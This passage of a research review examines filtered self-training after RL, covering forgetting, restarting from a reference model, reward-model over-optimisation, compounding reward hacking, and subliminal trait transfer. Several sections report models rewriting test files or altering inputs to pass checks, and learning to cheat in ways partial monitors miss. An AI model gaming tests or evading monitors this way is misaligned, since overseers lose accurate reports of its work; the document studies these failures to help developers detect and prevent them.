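The strongest evidence that the damaged models still had their mathematical ability is how easily they recovered. The researchers fine-tuned them on a small number of ordinary chat answers that the same models had written before the damage. This usually restored most of the lost performance, even though the answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests and could hardly have retaught the models mathematics. Starting a damaged model's response with a short passage written by the model before the damage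 also helped.

Other tests pointed the same way:

- **Lists of numbers.** Training on another model's number sequences did much less harm than training on its chat answers, although the numbers were harder for the model to predict.
- **Two modes.** The researchers mixed the two kinds of data and marked each with its own label in the prompt. The damage appeared only under the label for the other model's answers.
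- **Answers without reasoning.** Models that can reason before they answer lost less when training covered only their final answers and left the reasoning alone.

The researchers call the two-mode result strong evidence that the training had not simply added noise to the weights. They consider the other pieces of evidence for their explanation weak individually but compelling together. But when they updated all the weights instead of a small added set, Qwen models recovered fully and Llama 3.3 70B did not. RL only sometimes restored performance.

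Reasoning style might explain part of the loss in *SRFT*. RL had reinforced the model's own way of solving problems, and SFT then trained it to write like DeepSeek-R1. If style was the cause, training on a small set of answers from the RL checkpoint might have recovered much of the 12-point loss, but Fu and colleagues did not try this. Style is a less convincing explanation for Chen and colleagues' results with self-generated answers, because those answers were already in the model's own style.

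### Three tests of a model's own answers

The researchers who studied reasoning style also trained models on their own chat answers and found little or no loss. Training on answers the model wrote when prompted to sound like a pirate also did little harm, except on an instruction-following test that penalises that style. But Chen and colleagues' models lost up to 34.6 points when trained on their own answers, and Thinking Machines saw instruction-following decline when it trained Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered samples.

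| Experiment | Prompts | Filter | Effect of training on own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-style experiments | General chat | None described | Little or no loss |
| Thinking Machines | General chat and instructions | None | IF-eval fell at every practical learning rate |
| Chen and colleagues, two small models | One task at a time | Correct answers only | 3.0 to 34.6 points lost on other tasks |

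The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference between Chen and colleagues' results and the others. General chat prompts cover many kinds of request, so training a model on its own answers to them reinforces a wide range of behaviour. Chen and colleagues trained on about 10,000 to 13,000 prompts from a single task. All their MMLU prompts, for example, specified the same answer format. The correctness filter also shifted the training data away from the model's normal output, which unfiltered samples match on average.

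Neither point explains why Thinking Machines saw a decline on broad, unfiltered data. The decline may have been small, since the company describes it without giving a figure. The company also used a learning rate chosen for teaching a model new documents. The reasoning-style experiments mostly used LoRA, which may limit how much the model changes.

Thinking Machines blames drift caused by random differences between batches. Comparing the average SFT updates for stored and fresh samples helps to show when this drift would continue:

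$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right] = -\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right] = 0$$

With enough stored samples from the original policy π₀, the average update pulls the model back whenever it drifts. The pull competes with random variation between batches, which has more effect at a higher learning rate. This fits the company's observation that when it lowered the learning rate steadily to zero, IF-eval stopped falling, although the score did not recover before training ended.

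Training on fresh, unfiltered samples pulls the model neither towards its original behaviour nor away from it. Once a random update has changed the model, the next samples include the change, and nothing in training reverses it. Fresh sampling prevents old answers from pulling the model off course, but it does not hold the model to its original behaviour. Small losses could build up this way over many rounds, as happened to translation and reading comprehension in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*.

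Training on answers from earlier versions of a model can keep it close to its earlier behavior on the prompts those answers cover. This may be how Meta repaired Llama 2's rhyming when it added such answers to the training data. A fixed teacher can have the same effect without stored answers. After training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher for on-policy distillation. IF-eval rose from 79% to 83%, two points below the original model's score, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

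The choice of teacher seems to matter for this kind of training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) let a model with a worked example in its prompt teach the same model without one. They report much less forgetting than with SFT. *Denser neq Better* tested a related method, self-distillation policy optimization, and found that the method sped up learning on the new task but did not prevent forgetting, and could make performance collapse on unfamiliar tasks. Both methods train on the model's own samples, so on-policy data alone can't be enough to prevent forgetting.

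### What the starting weights contribute

Most of these experiments vary the data and keep the starting weights the same, so they are better evidence about fresh samples than about restarting. The theory in *RL's Razor* is also about staying close to the starting model. It predicts that fresh samples will help preserve that model's abilities, whether it is an RL checkpoint or the reference model. But the reference model may lack much of what the checkpoint learned through RL.

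Chen and colleagues' closest experiment to a restart is SFT on saved GRPO answers, which trains the initial weights on answers that RL produced. It caused little forgetting, which is encouraging for teams that prefer to restart. However, the researchers measured forgetting against the initial model, so they would have missed the loss of any ability that GRPO had improved but the saved answers did not show.

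The direct comparisons of starting weights favour restarting, but their conditions differ from a round of self-training after RL. Singh and colleagues found better transfer to a second programming test when they restarted ReST-EM, but their earlier rounds were supervised. Fu and colleagues started from an RL checkpoint, but they trained it on another model's answers, which are the most likely to conflict with what the model had learned from RL.

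An experiment could separate the effects of fresh sampling and starting weights with four training runs, two from the RL checkpoint and two from the reference model. For each starting point, one run would use a fixed set of answers generated by the checkpoint, and the other would use fresh answers generated by the model as it trains. All four runs would use the same prompts and filter, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. The researchers would then compare each resulting model with the RL checkpoint on the trained task and on abilities that the prompts do not cover. If the runs on fresh answers retained more for both starting points, frequent sampling would matter more than the choice of weights. If the runs from the checkpoint retained more with both kinds of data, its weights would preserve abilities that the reference model does not gain from training on the answers.

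## What errors and bad behaviours pass the filter

A new round can preserve every earlier ability and still make the model worse, because a filter can remove only the faults it checks for. A verifier that compares final numbers does not check the reasoning behind them, and a test suite does not check whether the model rewrote the tests. Four kinds of fault can get through. A reward model may overrate some answers, so the filter favours them. An answer may cheat in a way that satisfies the check. A correct answer may rest on bad reasoning. Answers with nothing visibly wrong may still carry a trait of the model that wrote them.

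### Reward-model errors that selection favours

A reward model's score reflects partly an answer's quality and partly error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which the best-of-K answer's score exceeds the mean score is error. The selected answer's quality still rises with K, but only half as fast as its score.

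Rare but large reward-model errors do more harm. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that the reward model badly overrates, such as an invented citation, and always wins when it appears. Taking the best of 4 selects a flawed answer for 0.4% of prompts, and taking the best of 32 does so for 3.2%. If the model learns to match the best-of-32 winners, and the next round again takes the best of 32 with the same reward model, flawed answers win on 64% of prompts.

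Researchers call this problem over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the score from a fixed reward model almost always keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it rises for a time and then often falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy reward models and supplied the true score. At a given KL divergence, best-of-K selection tended to improve the true score more than RL did, but also to over-optimise more. The relationship between proxy and true scores was similar for both methods, so replacing RL with a filter does not avoid the problem. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

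### Three starting points for repeated rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether repeating the whole process fixes these errors. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and ran PPO against it. The policy was Pythia-410m, a very small open model, and the main reward models had 70 million parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of human annotators.

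One study compared starting each round from the SFT model, from the last round's policy, and from a mixture that averaged the last policy's weights with the weights that policy had started from.

| Start of each round | Result |
|---|---|
| SFT model | Least over-optimisation; the true reward improved from round to round |
| Last policy | Over-optimised again in round two and did not recover; the average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four |
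| Mixture | Improved steadily, but did not rescue the worst runs or catch up with the SFT restarts |

The runs that continued from the last policy began each round far from the SFT model. Their output had also become less varied, so PPO had few alternatives to reward. The mixture did better with a larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect it might match the SFT restarts after more rounds. They also note that restarting limits how much the policy can gain from further optimisation.

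This is good evidence for restarting after a policy has learned bad behaviour from a reward model, but a restart would help less in RFT. When Wolf and colleagues restarted, the new policy learned from its own fresh answers. The faulty policy's answers affected it only through the reward model, which was trained on them after the gold model had marked the bad ones as worse. In RFT, the restarted model trains directly on the faulty policy's answers that passed the filter.

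### How cheating compounds

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are cheats that always pass the filter, while honest answers pass one time in three. Out of 100 answers, 10 cheats and 30 honest answers pass, so cheats make up 25% of the answers that pass. If the model learns to cheat at that rate, 25 of its next 100 answers are cheats and 25 of the 75 honest ones pass, so the share of cheats among passing answers rises to 50%. After another round, the share is 75%.

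In general, let c be the share of answers that cheat, a the pass rate of cheats, and h the pass rate of honest answers. The share of cheats among the survivors, c′, follows from

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{a}{h}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here a/h is 3, so the odds of cheating triple each round, from 1:9 to 1:3, 1:1 and 3:1.

Honest answers that pass fall from 30% of the original model's output to 25%, 17% and 8% after successive rounds. The measured pass rate makes this decline look like progress, because it rises from 40% to 50%, 67% and 83% over the same rounds.

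The example assumes that developers keep every answer that passes the filter, that each new model matches those answers exactly, and that each round uses fresh prompts of equal difficulty. It also assumes that training does not make honest answers more accurate. If training did improve them, cheating would spread more slowly, but its share of answers would still grow as long as cheats always passed and some honest answers failed.

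When prompts differ in difficulty, the selection rule affects the share of cheats in the training data. Suppose honest answers pass 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 5% of the time on a hard one. If 10% of the answers to each prompt are cheats, and all of these pass, cheats make up 11% of the survivors on the easy prompt and 69% on the hard one. Keeping every survivor gives a dataset with 19% cheats. Keeping one randomly chosen survivor per prompt raises the expected share to 40%. A cap that stops easy prompts from dominating the data can therefore double the share of cheats.

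### Adding a detector

Adding a cheating detector to the filter lowers a, the rate at which cheats pass. If the detector catches a share d of the cheats and never flags an honest answer, a falls from 1 to 1 − d, and cheating declines only when 1 − d is smaller than h, the rate at which honest answers pass. The detector has to catch more than two-thirds of the cheats in the main example, and more than 95% where honest answers pass only 5% of the time.

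The kinds of cheats the detector misses matter as much as the number it misses. The table shows what share of the remaining samples are cheats after each round of filtering.

| Detector | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Misses half of the cheats, at random | 14% | 20% | 27% |
| Misses a fifth of the cheats, at random | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Always misses one method, which a fifth of the cheats use at the start | 6% | 17% | 38% |

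The last two detectors catch the same share of cheats at the start and give the same result in round one. In later rounds, filtering with the detector that can't detect one cheating method trains the model to use that method.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained SmolLM2-135M, a tiny language model, in six environments with monitors that could detect only some ways of cheating. When the detected cheats were filtered out or penalised, the model kept cheating, but almost always in ways the monitors could not detect.

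### A few cheats in a large dataset

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a case that began with very little cheating, unlike the compounding example, which begins with a lot. They set the Countdown number puzzle as a programming task, with one file for the solution and another for the test. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could cheat by changing the numbers in the solution file or rewriting the test file so that every answer passed.

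Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini solve the puzzles and kept the 15,599 answers that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating. The model sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, which is why hard prompts are risky. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on all the kept answers and ran GRPO with the same test as the reward.

Before this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during RL. The researchers fine-tuned the models that had resisted, then repeated the RL. These models still almost never cheated at the start of RL, but several began to within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B went on to cheat in 80% to 90% of answers during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

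A further test kept the dataset at 2,000 answers and varied the share of cheats. When 5% of the answers were cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at cheating about 19% of the time. With 10% or 20%, its cheating rate reached roughly half. This is better evidence that the cheats were responsible than comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, because the amount of training was held fixed.

A safety test run right after the filtered round would have found almost nothing, because the cheating appeared only when RL began to reward it. A team that plans more RL after a filtered round therefore needs to repeat its tests during that training. The answers in this experiment came from an unrelated model, but cheats from an RL checkpoint could enter the data in the same way.

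*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the finding that models which learn to cheat during RL also do worse on broader tests of misaligned behaviour. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits the cheating, reduced this broader misalignment. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents meant to change the model's beliefs about cheating did not, even though tests suggested that the model had adopted the intended beliefs.

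### Correct answers with bad reasoning

Some samples that pass the filter have correct, honest final responses but train the model to reason badly. The simplest example is a lucky guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. A quarter of its guesses are right, which adds another 20% of the set, so half of the samples that pass contain reasoning that did not produce the answer. Judging the reasoning separately, as Tencent did for Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, removes some of these.

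In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a LessWrong post, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the wrong one, which it did 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a judge model and manual review to remove any remaining answers that cheated, which left 146.

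They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers with the system prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, the resulting model cheated significantly more often than the original. When they left the prompt in place during training, cheating fell.

The reasoning in the training data may explain this. Half of the answers mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that one was wrong. Although the final code was honest, the model was learning to think about the tests without being asked.

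Readers of the post questioned whether the data was free of cheats. The researchers had found two or three that the judge missed, so there may be a few more. However, the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. The researchers agreed that training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would be a valuable test, but they had not run it. They are almost certain that this mechanism does not explain why leading models cheat today.

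Ordinary RFT uses the same prompt for sampling and training, and the experiment suggests that this is important. A team that samples with a special prompt to get better answers, then trains without it, is repeating the researchers' procedure. Restarting from the reference model is similar, because the RL checkpoint's answers come from tendencies that the reference model lacks, much as the honest answers came from a prompt that was left out of training.

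### Traits in answers that look clean

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through answers that have no apparent connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported it in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it:

1. Researchers give a model a trait, for example with a system prompt saying that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
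2. The teacher writes answers on an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. A filter removes badly formatted answers and any reference to the trait.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers.
5. They fine-tune a second copy on answers from the model without the trait, as a control.

The student often acquires the teacher's trait. Using Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 lists of numbers, van der Weijden and colleagues found that a student trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to favour Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers about its favourite politician, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral8B.

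Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Owls* whether a teacher model can pass on cheating, which matters more than an animal preference. They altered the internal activations of a Qwen3.6-27B teacher so that it tried to hack a chess environment in every game, then had it write 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from the unaltered model or from randomly altered ones.

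Dubiński and colleagues trained the chess students to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which gave them more information than RFT would, because RFT uses only sampled tokens. In another experiment, they tried to transfer the ability to predict a small neural network's outputs. Training on the probabilities partly worked, but training on sampled tokens taught only the output format.

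Sampled text was enough to transfer some skill at counting letters. A student improved from 27.3% to 44.1% after training on answers to unrelated instructions, written by a teacher that had been trained to count letters. A control trained on the base model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A restart can benefit from the same effect, because the samples that pass the filter may transfer skills unrelated to the training prompts.

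### Objections to subliminal learning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA's small set of added weights. In their experiments with open models, transfer was strongest at a medium number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the prompt. In one setting, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

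If this holds generally, a developer who updates every weight faces much less risk, but the question is still open. Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent effects with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues concentrated on favourite animals, and a trait may behave differently when the answers are long reasoning instead of lists of numbers. The students in the main experiments of Dubiński and colleagues all used LoRA, so those results cannot be used to answer the objection.

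Researchers also disagree about how closely related the two models must be. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises the theory from Cloud and colleagues as predicting transfer when the student starts close enough to the teacher. Their proof covers a single training step.

Traits seem to pass from teacher to student much more easily when the two models share an ancestor, though this isn't strictly necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares related and unrelated students on the same million lists of numbers, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote under a prompt to love cats. After training on these lists, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers. Llama 3.1 8B, the unrelated student, did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using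 Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can transfer between unrelated models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, as they often do in a general SFT round.

### What each starting point keeps

A round that starts from the RL checkpoint also starts with that checkpoint's faults. Training on honest samples that passed the filter may reduce a fault on the prompts in the dataset, but nothing in the round directly corrects it on other prompts.

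Restarting discards those weights, and how much this helps depends on how closely the new model fits the answers that pass the filter. In the main example of compounding, the starting weights did not matter because each new model matched those answers exactly. In a second example, the reference model never cheats, and training moves a model only halfway from its starting rate of cheating to the rate among the answers that pass. A model that continues from the previous round's weights cheats in 18%, 28% and 41% of answers after the first, second and third rounds, and eventually in nearly all of them. A model that restarts from the reference each round cheats in 13%, 15% and 17%, and its rate levels off at 25%. Restarting slows and limits the growth of cheating, but the filter still lets cheating answers into every new dataset.

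Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, is a risk specific to restarting from the reference model. As in the standard experiment, the RL checkpoint acts as the teacher and the reference model as the student. Transfer is strongest when the two share an ancestor, as they do here. Switching to an unrelated base model should reduce the risk, but the filtered samples would then come from a model unrelated to the one being trained, which tends to cause more forgetting.

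The same samples that pass the filter may also affect the two starting points in opposite ways. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the original prompt. GPT-4o then cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. By analogy, honest answers that dwell on the tests might improve an RL checkpoint that often cheats and harm a reference model that rarely does. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiment compared different models rather than two checkpoints of one model.

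Further RL or distillation can also spread faults. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student model that at first rarely produced badly flawed answers. The teacher scored those answers highly, so training made them more common until performance collapsed. A similar failure occurred with either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher.

### Independent checks

The best addition to a filter is a check that the model cannot influence. In *Countdown-Code*, a program that evaluated the submitted expression with the original numbers would have removed every cheat. Khalifa and colleagues had such a program but kept it out of the filter and the reward to imitate tasks where no exact check exists.

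When developers must rely on imperfect checks, they should use checks that miss different cheats. If two checks each miss 20% of cheats and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same cheats, the second check adds nothing, and the model can still learn those cheats.

The same reasoning applies to judge models. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write invented words or numbers, which a judge scored for GRPO. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, prompted or trained to love one animal. The student never saw anything the judge wrote, but in 17 of 46 valid experiments its preferences moved towards the judge's animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred another animal.

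The shifts were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative likelihood of the two animals' names. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. A best-of-K filter also selects by a judge's scores, so it might pass on traits in the same way, but Kim and Choi did not test one. Using a judge from another family is an easy precaution.

Another approach removes known flaws from the reward itself. *IR³* (2026) proposes separating the part of a learned reward that reflects genuine quality from the part that reflects exploits. Developers can then subtract the exploit part, select the answers that still score well, and fine-tune on them. This can help only with exploits the method has identified.

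### Refreshed reward models

Retraining the reward model on the latest policy's answers, as Meta did for Llama 2, corrects errors that selection has begun to exploit. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the gap between the reward model's scores and the true scores narrowed over the rounds, but improvement slowed after the third and some over-optimisation remained. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds, rather than only the newest, worked best. With small models, averaging several reward models gave little or no advantage over using the latest one.

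These results depend on accurate labels. The gold model was correct by definition, so every refresh gave accurate information about the policy's new mistakes. Answers that fool the reward model may also fool human annotators, whose preferences would then confirm the error.

Training the reward model on more comparisons of the same kind brings diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the gain by only about 40%. A team with a limited budget probably benefits more from comparisons that target the newest policy's suspicious answers.

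### Human audits

People can find cheats that a program misses if they read enough answers. If 1.2% of the answers that pass the filter are cheats, as in *Countdown-Code*, a random sample of 50 has only a 45% chance of containing at least one. A sample of 250 has a 95% chance. A reader who recognises only half of the cheats would need to read about 500 answers for the same 95% chance of finding one. Auditors should therefore read more of the passing answers to prompts with low pass rates, where cheats are likely to be concentrated, and should read the reasoning as well as the result.

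Reading the answers that pass the filter is not a reliable way to find subliminal traits. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a panda-loving teacher from numbers written by the control, and it did barely better than chance. To find such traits, a team has to test the trained model. Following the design of Cloud and colleagues, it could fine-tune one copy of the reference model on the RL checkpoint's filtered answers and another on the reference model's own filtered answers to the same prompts. Differences between the two copies would show what the checkpoint's answers had passed on, including the skills the team wanted to transfer.

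That comparison still requires tests for particular behaviours. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to find and block inherited traits without knowing in advance what they are. Other remedies constrain the training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) limits how far the model can move along a direction associated with a trait, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) suppresses a habit of answering in French while keeping much of the intended gain on GSM8K. Both of these papers' experiments used traits the researchers had planted, which is an easier problem than a real team would face.

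*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* describes a method that steers known forms of cheating into a separate set of added weights, then deletes those weights before deployment. In one experiment, the model cheated with trivial tests in up to 38% of runs before the deletion and in almost none afterwards. It also kept a gain of about 16 percentage points in honestly solved tasks. The method has to be in place during RL, so it can't repair a checkpoint already trained without it.

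### Data from before the fault

If a team knows roughly when a fault appeared, it can return to an earlier checkpoint and sample new answers from it, or reuse answers saved at the time. In the compounding example, going back two rounds from a model that cheats half the time recovers one that cheats 10% of the time. The team still has to fix the filter, or the fault will grow again.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* gives some support for starting a new round from a cleaner model. Masking the flawed answers during training let the student recover from collapse, while starting from a student with a cleaner distribution of answers avoided it.

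Older data lacks whatever the model learned later, so the team may have to repeat useful RL. The fault may also be older than it seems. In *Countdown-Code*, the fine-tuned models almost never cheated until RL began, so a team that went back to the last checkpoint with a low rate of cheating would have chosen one already trained on the cheats. To date a fault properly, a team needs to check the training data as well as the behaviour of each saved checkpoint.
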